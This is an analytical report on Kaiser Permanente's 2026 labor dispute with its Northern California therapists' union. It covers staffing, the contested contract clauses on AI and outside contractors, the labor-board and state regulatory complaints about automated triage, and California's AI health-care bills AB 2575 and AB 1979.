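Kaiser employs more mental health clinicians in Northern California than it did five years ago, and it cites this as evidence that it is not replacing therapists. But fewer of them seem to do triage, which the union cites as evidence that Kaiser is replacing therapists.

### Staffing figures

Before the March strike, besides citing the 25% rise in licensed clinicians over five years and the lack of layoffs, Kaiser Permanente told its therapists that it had doubled its mental health workforce in ten. (In a statement to KQED, this became "nearly doubled".)

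The number of Northern California mental health workers NUHW represents has also grown. It was about 2,000 when they ratified their last contract (KQED, 2022) and is now 2,400, an increase of about 20% in less than four years.

Kaiser's two percentages suggest that growth has slowed. If the workforce doubled in ten years and grew by 25% in the second five, it grew by 60% in the first five. This calculation is rough because Kaiser did not say that the doubling applies only to licensed clinicians or only to Northern California. Kaiser was also obliged to do some of the hiring under the 2022 contract, in which it promised to take on more therapists.

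In April, Kaiser Permanente said its record on employment and retention "speaks for itself." But in Southern California, one in four therapists hired between January 2021 and August 2024 had left by the start of their strike, according to Kaiser figures that NUHW cited. Many of them had no traditional pension, which made them more likely to leave, so the rate in Northern California may be different.

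The union's best staffing evidence comes from Walnut Creek. The triage team there had nine clinicians when Harimandir Khalsa joined about three years ago. By August 2026 it had three, according to Romeo. In Oakland, Ilana Marcucci-Morris stopped doing triage in May 2025 and was working in the intake department by early 2026.

Neither case involves a known layoff. The six clinicians who left Khalsa's team may have moved to other work, as Marcucci-Morris did, or quit and not been replaced. In July, KQED reported the union's warning that Kaiser's proposals would let it lay off "more" therapists, but NUHW's fact sheet from that month mentions no past layoffs. Kaiser's claim about layoffs therefore seems true. A count of triage clinicians across the region, before 2024 and now, would show whether Walnut Creek is typical.

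### Clerks, software and contractors

Khalsa told KQED that Kaiser was using phone operators and online questionnaires in place of her team. Operators with a script took over the region's phone line in January 2024, some months after she arrived. By publishing how many new patients phone and how many use the e-visit, Kaiser could show whether unlicensed operators or software took over most of the missing clinicians' work. The answer matters for the contract because a promise about AI would not bring back work that went to operators.

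Moving therapists from triage to treatment can make sense when staff are scarce, because it frees time for therapy, but the gain depends on accurate screening. Khalsa and Marcucci-Morris told Romeo that they now spend more time on "service recovery", which means calming patients who went to the wrong place first and regaining their trust.

Kaiser also says it has added more than 17,000 providers to its networks since 2022, about seven times the number of therapists in this dispute. The two numbers are not comparable because a contractor may see only one or two Kaiser patients, and Kaiser also has networks outside Northern California.

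Kaiser could hire more therapists and still outsource a larger share of its care. In an invented example, Kaiser's own therapists provide all 100,000 appointments that patients need in a year. Five years later, Kaiser has laid off no therapists and employs 25% more of them, who provide 125,000 appointments. Patients now need 200,000, so contractors provide the other 75,000, and the employees' share has fallen from 100% to 62.5%. Therapists could judge their future better from the actual share of care that Kaiser's employees provide than from either side's figures.

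### The three disputed proposals

NUHW objects most strongly to three of Kaiser's positions in the contract talks, which it calls the "Terrible Three". The table is based on the union's fact sheet, and the quotations are the union's excerpts from contract language.

| Subject | What the union wants | What Kaiser proposes |
|---|---|---|
| New technology, including AI | A statement that its use "is not to replace but to assist" employees | No such statement, but a joint committee on AI |
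| Outside therapists | To keep the present language, that using them "will NOT result in the elimination" of employed clinicians | Language saying that using them may "result in the elimination" of employed clinicians, with severance packages |
| Model of care | No such clause | "Sole discretion" for Kaiser to "determine or modify" how it organizes and provides mental health care |

Kaiser accepted the wording on technology in its contract with NUHW's Southern California therapists. They ratified the contract in May 2025 after a 196-day strike, and it runs until 2028. The union's announcement at the time listed gains in pay, pensions and time for paperwork but did not mention AI. The clause became a major issue only after talks opened in Northern California that July and Kaiser refused to include it in the contract there.

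Marcucci-Morris told KQED that managers say they do not intend to replace therapists. She said that when the union asks them to put that in the contract, they answer that they can't predict the future and need flexibility. This is a union negotiator's paraphrase, but Kaiser gave much the same reason in its April message. It wrote that laws, regulations and technology change, and that it would not be prudent to accept "restrictive contract language that limits our ability to successfully adapt." Kaiser spokesperson Kathleen Chambers did not respond when Romeo asked about the clause.

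Kaiser's refusal to make a promise does not prove that it plans to replace anyone. It may reasonably worry about disputes over ordinary software. If note-taking software saved enough time for the current staff to do the work of 40 more therapists, the union could argue that the software had replaced 40 people. AI is also improving so quickly that a four-year promise is a serious commitment.

But Kaiser has already taken this risk in Southern California, and it has not explained in its messages to the northern therapists why their region is different. Its March message included the heading "AI (artificial intelligence) cannot replace mental health clinicians". If Kaiser were sure of that, it would give up little by making the promise. More likely, Kaiser does not know what AI will be able to do in a few years and wants to be free to decide then, which is roughly what the therapists fear.

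The two sides negotiated over the wording. Kaiser had made a counterproposal on new technology by mid-March, and the union presented its own later that month. Kaiser's messages do not quote either proposal.

### What the clause would require

The clause may be weaker than the union's slogans suggest. NUHW's *Following Special Hearing, San Francisco Becomes First City to Pass Resolution* (2026) describes the Southern California language as about the "intention" of new technologies. A breach of a statement of intention is harder to prove than a breach of a ban, because the union would have to show what the employer was trying to do.

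US union contracts usually let the union take an alleged violation to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. The table is a rough guess at how the clause would apply to things Kaiser has done or might do. An arbitrator could disagree, especially after reading the rest of the contract.

| Kaiser's action | Would the clause prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Laying off therapists and giving their patients a therapy chatbot | Probably, since this is the clearest case of replacement |
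| Using the e-visit in place of a triage clinician, who moves to other work | Unclear, because software takes over the work but the employee keeps a job |
| Having phone operators ask scripted questions | Probably not, because people are doing the work |
| Referring patients to an outside company that uses a chatbot | Probably not, unless the arbitrator treats the company's software as Kaiser's |
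| Using AI note-taking to add appointments, and not hiring successors for therapists who quit | Probably not, because the software assists the remaining therapists |

The clause would protect most against therapy by chatbot, which Kaiser is not known to provide, and much less against the changes therapists have already seen. As quoted, it also does not set a minimum number of therapists or require Kaiser to disclose how its software works.

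Events in Southern California support this reading. Kaiser had used clerks and scoring software there for about six years when it accepted the clause. Two months after members ratified the contract, NUHW was still complaining that unlicensed staff triaged Kaiser's patients throughout California.

The clause could still help the therapists. Kaiser would have to consider the risk of losing in arbitration before it replaced a therapist with software, and the union would have grounds to demand an explanation.

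### Layoffs and outside referrals

The proposal on outside therapists is a more immediate threat to jobs. Under the current contract, Kaiser can use contractors to meet the state's appointment deadlines, but not as a reason to eliminate its own clinicians' positions. NUHW says Kaiser wants to reverse that.

Kaiser replied in March that the union was citing language that had been in Kaiser's labor contracts "for decades" and making assumptions about its other proposals. Kaiser also told KQED that it does not plan to eliminate therapists' jobs. The union objects to the removal of a specific protection against losing jobs to contractors. Kaiser may have had general rules on layoffs and severance for decades, but that would not address this objection. In its messages to staff, Kaiser does not say whether the union quoted the new language correctly.

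Two weeks before the strike, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said it wanted to use its external network "without constraint" so that patients could get care when and where they need it. An outside therapist may be better for a patient who would otherwise wait several weeks for a Kaiser therapist. But Kaiser could use contractors for that purpose under the present contract language. It would need the new language only if it wanted the option of employing fewer therapists as a result.

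The proposals would have more effect together than separately. Kaiser could use its "sole discretion" over the model of care to start patients with moderate depression in an outside 12-week program. If its own therapists then had too few patients, the new language on outside providers would let Kaiser lay some of them off. Even if NUHW won its AI clause, the clause probably would not protect those jobs, because the program's patients would still have a human therapist.

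The union says the "sole discretion" clause would force therapists to give up clinical authority they need to do their jobs. The quoted words do not require this, because they cover how Kaiser organizes care in general, and a therapist would still have a professional duty to each patient. But Kaiser's general rules can limit what a therapist can offer, for example by setting how often most patients can have an appointment.

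### The agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions

Kaiser has agreed to much more detailed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a coalition representing about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other employees. In April 2026, Kaiser announced in *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* that members had ratified 52 contracts.

*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached the AI agreement. In 2025, a group of union and management representatives spent more than 150 hours on the subject. They argued most about when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from the start, when Kaiser first defines a problem and considers possible solutions. Managers doubted this was feasible, because some information is confidential and many parts of Kaiser make their own decisions about technology.

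The result was a national task force of five union and five management members. It will share information about planned technology, discuss either side's concerns and make recommendations. Kaiser's more than 3,500 teams of frontline workers and managers, which meet regularly to improve their departments, will get training so they can suggest uses for AI. In a preamble, the two sides agreed that AI should "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". They also promised timely communication about any new technology for monitoring workers.

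UNAC/UHCP, a large health care union in the Alliance, describes its protections more strongly. On its web page for members, *Contracts & Bargaining*, the union says it won language ensuring AI "does not come at the expense of the skilled professionals who deliver care." This is the union's own summary, so the contract may promise less.

In 2026, Kaiser offered NUHW a committee that it called comparable. Kaiser Permanente (2026) said in June that the committee would include Kaiser leaders, mental health clinicians and union representatives, and would give "input and recommendations" on AI in mental health care. It also said NUHW rejected the offer without discussing its substance. NUHW calls the committee "powerless" because Kaiser could ignore its recommendations and veto the union's choice of members.

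The first objection also applies to the Alliance's task force, which only makes recommendations. The second points to a real difference, if NUHW has described the offer correctly. The Alliance has half the seats on its task force, and the management members are supposed to include people who make decisions about technology spending. An advisory committee is also more useful when both sides expect management to listen, and the Alliance has a 29-year partnership with Kaiser, while NUHW has spent much of the past few years on strike or filing complaints.

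In August, Kaiser Permanente told therapists in *NUHW bargaining next steps* (2026) that the MIT Sloan School of Management had recognized the Alliance's deal as a "landmark agreement". The praise comes from the executive summary of a report by Kochan and colleagues. According to a note in the report, an AI program wrote the first draft of the summary, which they then edited. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with ideas for involving workers in AI decisions, so the group were not entirely outside observers. Their report also gives NUHW some support, as it concludes that workers need both formal structures and leverage to have an effective voice, and that the Alliance's agreement still has to be shown to work in practice.

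Unlike the clause, a committee would let members ask what software the e-visit uses or suggest a better question about suicide for the phone script. But the committee could not stop Kaiser from replacing a therapist. Kaiser and NUHW could agree to both the committee and the clause, and Kaiser's description of its committee doesn't rule that out.

### The labor-board charge

NUHW has also challenged the new triage system under federal labor law. It filed an unfair labor practice charge before the strike vote, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The National Labor Relations Board handles such charges. Employers have a duty to bargain over changes in working conditions, which can include moving union members' work to other employees.

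Kaiser might reply that the old contract already allowed it to reorganize the work, or that the charge came too late. The usual deadline is six months after the union learns of a change, and the central phone line opened in January 2024. The strength of the second defense would depend on when NUHW filed and whether later changes, such as sending returning patients to the call center in 2025, count separately.

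Employers must also give a union the information it needs for bargaining. The union's side says Kaiser withheld the phone scripts, details of the e-visit's technology and proof of the safeguards for recorded sessions. Such a refusal can itself be an unfair labor practice if the information is relevant, although an employer can sometimes protect confidential material. Kaiser would struggle to argue that the scripts are irrelevant to a dispute over who does triage.

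A charge is an accusation that the board's staff investigate. They either dismiss it or issue a complaint, which normally goes to a judge. Neither side appears to have announced an outcome. If the union won, the board could order Kaiser to bargain over the new triage system and possibly to restore the old one in the meantime. Such an order would help triage clinicians far more than the AI clause.

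### Mediation and the state of the talks

In January 2026, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on safety that would give clinicians Kaiser's policies on workplace violence and threatening patients. But Kaiser said in June, after 34 bargaining sessions, that the talks were at a standstill. Both sides agreed to mediation, in which a mediator helps them look for a compromise but cannot impose one.

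In *An update on contract negotiations* (2026), Kaiser Permanente accused NUHW's leaders of "stalling" because they were not available until August. The union blamed the standstill in negotiations on the three proposals Kaiser had made the previous summer.

Pay is also unsettled. Kaiser has offered raises totaling 17.5% over four years, compared with 20% in NUHW's Southern California contract and 21.5% in the Alliance's contracts. The raises would start only after ratification, with no back pay, so therapists lose money while the talks continue. In August, Kaiser estimated that a therapist with a master's degree and seven years' experience could have earned up to $5,900 more under its earlier offers.

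NUHW reported on 1 September that four days of mediation, from 11 to 14 August, had produced no progress and that no further dates had been set. San Francisco's supervisors passed a resolution against Kaiser's proposals the same day. The union's members had authorized a three-day strike but had not scheduled it. KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) also reported that there was still no deal.

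It is unclear whether the therapists had a contract by early December 2026. Neither Kaiser nor NUHW appears to have announced an agreement or a date for the three-day strike. Without a new contract, US labor law generally requires an employer to keep most of the old terms, probably including the protection against losing jobs to contractors. If bargaining reaches a genuine deadlock, an employer can usually impose much of its final offer, though an unresolved unfair labor practice can prevent this. Kaiser does not appear to have tried to impose an offer.

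## State law, regulators and public hearings

California's health plan regulator could order Kaiser to change its triage system, whatever the labor board decides about bargaining. NUHW asked for such an order in its July 2026 complaint, mainly under two sections of the state's Health and Safety Code. Section 1367.03 governs who may assess patients, and section 1367.01 governs coverage decisions. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on how either section applies to Kaiser's phone screening or e-visit.

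### Who may do triage

Under section 1367.03, a health plan must offer triage or screening by telephone at all hours. It must not keep members waiting more than 30 minutes to speak with a doctor, registered nurse or other qualified health professional. The law counts an assessment as triage only if it is made in communication with one of these people.

The section has a separate rule for unlicensed staff who answer calls. They may ask questions on behalf of a licensed colleague to refer the caller to licensed staff. But they may not "under any circumstances" use the answers to evaluate the caller's condition or "determine when an enrollee needs to be seen" by a licensed professional.

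This rule seems to allow some of what Kaiser's phone operators do. An operator who transfers a caller reporting thoughts of self-harm to a licensed clinician is doing what the law describes. It is much harder to defend an operator who hears the caller's answers and then chooses between an appointment within 48 hours and one within 10 business days, because the operator is deciding when the patient needs to be seen. An operator who refers someone to an outside company because the symptoms seem mild to moderate has also evaluated the patient's condition.

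The law forbids unlicensed staff to use the answers for these purposes, and following a script is one way of using them. This applies even if, as Kaiser could argue, the operators only follow a script and decide nothing. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told Romeo that California law requires a licensed professional to decide what level of care a patient needs.

A better defense is that the law requires Kaiser to make triage available but doesn't require every patient to go through it. A receptionist can lawfully book the next free appointment for anyone who asks. Kaiser's operators would probably comply if they did only that and offered a licensed clinician to anyone who was unsure or in distress. The legal problem arises when operators ask about symptoms and act on the answers. Kaiser could still ask about self-harm if it used the answer only to decide whom to transfer.

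This section applies less clearly to the e-visit, because the ban on using patients' answers covers unlicensed staff who handle calls, and the e-visit is a web form. The definition of triage is more useful to the union. No professional communicates with the patient before the recommendation appears, so the e-visit cannot count as triage. NUHW argues that patients therefore go without legally guaranteed triage until their first appointment, if they ever book one.

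Kaiser's reply that patients can phone instead is valid only if the phone line provides lawful triage. If a patient reaches an operator with a script and cannot speak to a clinician within 30 minutes, the phone line does not make up for what the e-visit lacks. So the legality of the e-visit depends partly on whether the complaint about the operators is true.

NUHW also accuses Kaiser of practicing psychology, social work and counseling without a license. California's law on professional clinical counselors defines assessment to include "administering, scoring, and interpreting tests", and the e-visit certainly administers a test and probably scores it. But if that were enough to require a license, anyone who posted an automatically scored depression quiz online might be breaking the law. A regulator would probably want a narrower theory, such as one based on Kaiser using the score to direct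 its own patients' care.

### When software may decide

Subdivision (k) of section 1367.01 applies to a plan that uses an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" for utilization review, in which the plan decides whether care is medically necessary. The tool must not replace the decisions of health care providers, harm patients directly or indirectly, or deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may judge medical necessity, after considering the provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. These rules also apply when a contractor runs the software for the plan.

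Kaiser's denial that it uses AI therefore does not settle whether it complies. A program that adds up 15 answers and compares the total with a cut-off is an algorithm, and a spreadsheet that did the same would be a software tool. Kaiser's spokesperson told CalMatters that the e-visit does not use AI to determine medical necessity, but she did not rule out the use of a simpler tool.

But NUHW has to prove more than the use of an algorithm, because the rule covers only software used for utilization review, and a recommendation is not necessarily utilization review. The invented cases in the table illustrate the difficulty.

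| What happens | Is it utilization review? |
|---|---|
| A therapist requests 12 weekly sessions for a patient, and software refuses because the patient's depression score is only 9 | Yes. The software has denied a provider's request on grounds of medical necessity |
| A patient with a score of 9 fills in an online form and gets a link to an outside program but no link to a therapist at the plan | Unclear. The software has limited what the patient can book online, but no provider made a request and nobody refused one |
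| The same patient phones to ask for a therapist at the plan, and an operator refuses because of the score | Probably, though the plan could argue that it still offered therapy elsewhere |

Kaiser and the union can each find support in the wording of the law. Section 1367.01 begins by describing plans that review "requests by providers", and subdivision (k) requires the reviewer to consider "the requesting provider's recommendation". Kaiser can argue that no provider is making a request when a patient fills in the e-visit. The union can point to another part of subdivision (k), which refers to "requests for covered health care services" without specifying who makes them.

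The question is harder at Kaiser because it both insures and treats its members, so it can steer a patient toward a cheaper kind of care without anyone filing a request. At many other insurers, an outside therapist may send in a request that the insurer approves or denies, which leaves a record. NUHW argues that members cannot get covered therapy without a referral from Kaiser, so a tool that controls referrals also controls access to care. This is a reasonable argument about the law's purpose, though it may stretch the text.

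NUHW writes that the e-visit's recommendations "clearly" constitute utilization management, but its complaint offers little evidence for this. The union's four test runs show only what the software offered, and the complaint doesn't describe a member who then asked for a Kaiser therapist and was turned down. A few such cases would help the union considerably, as would an internal document stating that the cut-offs reflect which patients need which level of care.

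NUHW makes a related argument about the questionnaires. California limits the criteria that plans may use to decide the level of mental health care a patient needs. The union says Kaiser must use two broader assessment tools, LOCUS for mental health and the ASAM criteria for addiction, and cannot substitute depression and anxiety scores. This argument also depends on whether the e-visit decides the level of care, and Kaiser could say that a clinician does so later.

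Subdivision (k) adds little to the union's case about the phone screening. The operators' script is an algorithm in the broad sense, but NUHW would have to show that booking an appointment is utilization review. Under section 1367.03, the union only has to show that unlicensed staff used the answers in a forbidden way, and it has Kaiser's own scripts and a manager's message as evidence.

### Earlier settlements

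Regulators had penalized Kaiser over mental health care long before NUHW complained about algorithms. In 2014, California fined it $4 million for long waits between therapy appointments. After complaints about its mental health care jumped in 2021, DMHC carried out a survey (an inspection of a health plan) and found serious delays. In a 2023 settlement, Kaiser agreed to pay a $50 million fine and invest $150 million in improving its programs. It now operates under a corrective action plan with quarterly reports to the state. Kaiser has largely attributed its past problems to a shortage of providers.

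The US Department of Labor, which oversees employer-sponsored health plans, reached its own settlement with Kaiser in February 2026. Kaiser agreed to pay more than $28 million to patients who had gone outside its network for mental health care between 2021 and 2024. The settlement concerned patient questionnaires, which Kaiser says did not involve AI.

That may well be true, and it would not make the accusation less serious. But the settlement is weak evidence about the e-visit, which Kaiser introduced in late 2023. For most of the period the department must have been examining other questionnaires, and it may not have examined the e-visit at all.

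The union says Kaiser's recent settlements cost over $230 million in total, while KQED reports a total of more than $231 million since 2023.

| Part of the total | Amount | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Fine under the 2023 DMHC settlement | $50 million | The state |
| Investment under the 2023 DMHC settlement | $150 million | Kaiser's own mental health programs |
| Payments under the 2026 Labor Department settlement | More than $28 million | Patients who went out of network |
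| Remainder | About $3 million | Unclear, but possibly a federal penalty |

The $50 million fine is about a fifth of the total and roughly equal to two days of Kaiser's 2025 net income of $9.3 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the total is money that Kaiser agreed to spend on its own services. Kaiser says it has invested more than $2 billion in mental health facilities and provider networks since 2020.

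### The 2025 survey and suicide screening

DMHC surveyed Kaiser's mental health services again and published its report in February 2025. DMHC described suicide screening during triage and intake as a professional standard and found that Kaiser had not shown enough oversight of this screening.

NUHW overstates this finding. In its complaint, the union argues that the e-visit unlawfully fails to screen for suicide risk and that DMHC cited Kaiser "for this precise violation". In the passage the union quotes, DMHC criticized Kaiser's oversight of suicide screening and did not mention an online questionnaire.

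The standard is more useful to the union than the finding. If the e-visit is triage, Kaiser should be using it to screen for suicide risk, but it includes no question about that risk. If Kaiser maintains that the e-visit is not triage, it has to show that patients who use it can get triage from a qualified professional elsewhere. Kaiser can't easily avoid both problems unless it adds the question or has a clinician contact patients.

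### DMHC's investigation

DMHC told CalMatters in July 2026 that it had received the complaint about the e-visit and was investigating. It declined to give details because its enforcement investigations are confidential. It also said no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over the plan's alleged use of algorithms and AI in mental health care, so the department may have no earlier decision to follow.

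The complaint about Northern California's phone operators was then a year old, and NUHW said the practices in it were "still unaddressed". As of early December 2026, DMHC does not appear to have announced a finding on that complaint, on the one about the e-visit, or on the earlier one about Southern California.

Neither the investigation nor the silence is strong evidence of who is right. A regulator can investigate an accusation because it would be serious if true, and the investigation can take years. About two years passed between the jump in complaints in 2021 and the settlement in 2023. At that pace, DMHC would not resolve the e-visit complaint until 2028.

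The investigation could still be the best chance of learning how the e-visit works. As Kaiser's regulator, DMHC can demand records that Kaiser has not given the union, such as the rule behind the recommendations and any log of clinicians reviewing patients' answers. The public might not see these records unless the case ends in a published settlement or order.

NUHW wants DMHC to order Kaiser to stop using unlicensed staff and automated triage, and to impose heavier fines because of the earlier settlements. It sent the same complaint to the Labor Department, which does not appear to have responded publicly. The union's legal argument is mostly about California law, which the Labor Department does not normally enforce. NUHW asked for state law to be enforced only "to the extent" that it applies to the employer plans in question.

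### The San Francisco hearing and resolution

The day after NUHW filed the complaint, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on Kaiser's contract proposals and their effect on mental health care. Supervisor Chyanne Chen had called the hearing after constituents, including Kaiser patients and employees, raised concerns. Therapists told the board that phone operators and algorithms had sent patients to inadequate telehealth services, and that distressed patients had waited weeks to see a person.

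Kaiser did not attend but sent a statement repeating its denial about AI and its defense of the clerical staff. In 2025 it had also declined to take part in a state legislative hearing on its mental health services.

Supervisor Rafael Mandelman took Kaiser's absence as a sign that the workers' account was "pretty accurate," but Kaiser had reason to avoid public questioning whether or not the account was true. Mediation was about three weeks away, and a new complaint had just arrived. Because Kaiser was absent, the supervisors heard detailed testimony from only one side, and Chen said that many of her questions went unanswered. She also said that she was not against technology and wanted to make sure Kaiser was not cutting corners on quality and safety.

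The board unanimously adopted a resolution on 1 September, according to *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser's use of AI* (Mok, 2026). The resolution urges Kaiser to drop contract proposals that the supervisors say would expand its use of AI and affect the quality of care. When Chen announced her plan for the resolution in July, she wanted it to support the union's contract clause on AI and to oppose a proposal that would let Kaiser refer more patients to outside contractors.

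The resolution does not bind Kaiser, because a city board does not regulate health plans. The city has more influence over Kaiser as a customer. San Francisco, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums in 2025 to cover more than 39,000 employees and retirees. They could threaten to leave Kaiser, but leaving would force thousands of people to change doctors, so Kaiser may not find the threat very convincing.

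### AB 2575, the vetoed bill

NUHW supported two of the bills on AI in health care that California's legislature passed in 2026. One of them, Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575, would have protected health workers who disagree with AI.

The final text, on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 2575*, 2026), refers to a "clinical decision support system", meaning an AI system whose output helps with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The bill would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding such a system or relying on it. It would also have let workers complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

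The bill would also have prevented a company that developed or used the system from escaping liability for harm to patients by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it. The worker's failure to step in would not have counted as a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the company's conduct and the injury.

Supporters wanted to protect nurses and other health workers, who may be disciplined for overriding a recommendation or blamed for following one that turns out to be wrong. National Nurses United (2026) argued that the bill would stop companies from using them as scapegoats. Ortega said, "Most Californians want their nurse—not a robot—making the final call."

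Kaiser and the California Hospital Association were among the signers of a March letter opposing the bill. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition letter from August, argued that the bill would let workers ignore potentially lifesaving information and leave hospitals unable to discipline or retrain them for mistakes. It also objected to the cost of complying, especially for hospitals that serve poor patients. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Romeo that health care needs room for "safe experimentation with oversight" and that the bill would lock in the status quo.

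The argument about discipline was the most serious, because the software can be right when a worker is wrong. Ortega told Capitol Weekly that nurses and other providers would still have to follow the standard of care. The final text did preserve that duty, along with the duty to follow an employer's other written policies. A hospital could still have disciplined a worker who violated the standard or those policies, but not by relying on a policy that required workers to accept the software's output. However, the hospital might have had to defend its reasons to the Labor Commissioner, which could have discouraged some justified discipline.

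The part of the bill most useful to Kaiser's therapists was dropped before the final vote. According to CalMatters' summary, earlier versions would have let staff who use these systems or see their output ask for a list of all the systems in use and, from July 2027, a summary of how each one works. Therapists have been asking Kaiser for this kind of information about the e-visit. The protection for overriding AI would have helped them less, since no therapist takes part when the e-visit makes a recommendation.

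The August letter called the disclosure rules a burden, particularly for older software that does not work like a modern AI model. This objection is weak if the e-visit uses only a short list of cut-offs, which Kaiser could describe in a paragraph. But the bill covered only AI systems, so Kaiser might have replied that it had nothing to disclose.

Legislators removed the disclosure rules from the bill in late August, and the Assembly approved the final version 51 to 16. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills that labor leaders had pushed for but vetoed two that would have protected health workers.

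### AB 1979, the new law

Newsom signed the other bill, AB 1979, on the same day. Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote it and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. Like most California bills, it should take effect on 1 January of the next year, 2027, so it does not apply to anything Kaiser did in 2026. The table lists its main terms, based on the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), with a rough guess at what they could mean for Kaiser.

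| Rule in AB 1979 | Possible effect at Kaiser |
|---|---|
| Health facilities must take reasonable steps to let licensed providers use their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care | Therapists could reject an AI recommendation, but this does not help where no therapist is involved |
| Facilities may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical work that legally requires a license | It could cover the scoring software in Southern California if that software is AI, but not a printed script |
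| Facilities may not let AI perform such work independently | It could cover the e-visit if the e-visit uses AI and recommending care counts as clinical work |
| Companies that offer health care chatbots to consumers must follow the state's medical privacy law | It could cover products such as Limbic's chatbot for patients |

The law does not apply to AI used for documentation that involves no professional judgment, which would probably exempt much AI note-taking. Its definition of clinical decision support also excludes appointment booking that does not require a license. That makes the dispute over whether Kaiser's operators and e-visit book appointments or assess patients relevant here too.

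Legislators changed the bill several times. The March version would have banned AI from any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). A later version would have required facilities to make sure no clinical decision rested "solely" on an AI system's output. The final law has neither rule but bans AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed people, which may leave room for AI to make a recommendation that a clinician quickly approves.

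The health workers' unions were pleased with AB 1979 but wanted more. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy, told Johnson that the new laws were "a step in the right direction". Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said there was still work to do on AI in health care. Newsom's office wrote in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) that the new protections "help keep people, not algorithms, at the center of healthcare decisions."

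AB 1979's two bans apply only to tools that include AI, while the older utilization review law also covers algorithms and other software. If Kaiser showed that the e-visit is not AI, it would have a complete defense under AB 1979 to the charge that AI was doing a clinician's work, but it would gain little under the older law.

Kaiser may also have to show which part of it runs the e-visit. AB 1979 applies to hospitals, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices, but does not list health plans. Kaiser includes all of these, as well as a health plan, and NUHW directed its complaint at the health plan.

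Other regulators besides DMHC will have an interest in the answers. AB 1979 lets professional licensing boards ask a court to stop AI from practicing a health profession without a license. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists and social workers, supported the bill, according to its *Bill Analysis* (2026). If the board took an interest in the e-visit, Kaiser might have to prove in court that the software is not AI, a claim it has so far made only to reporters.
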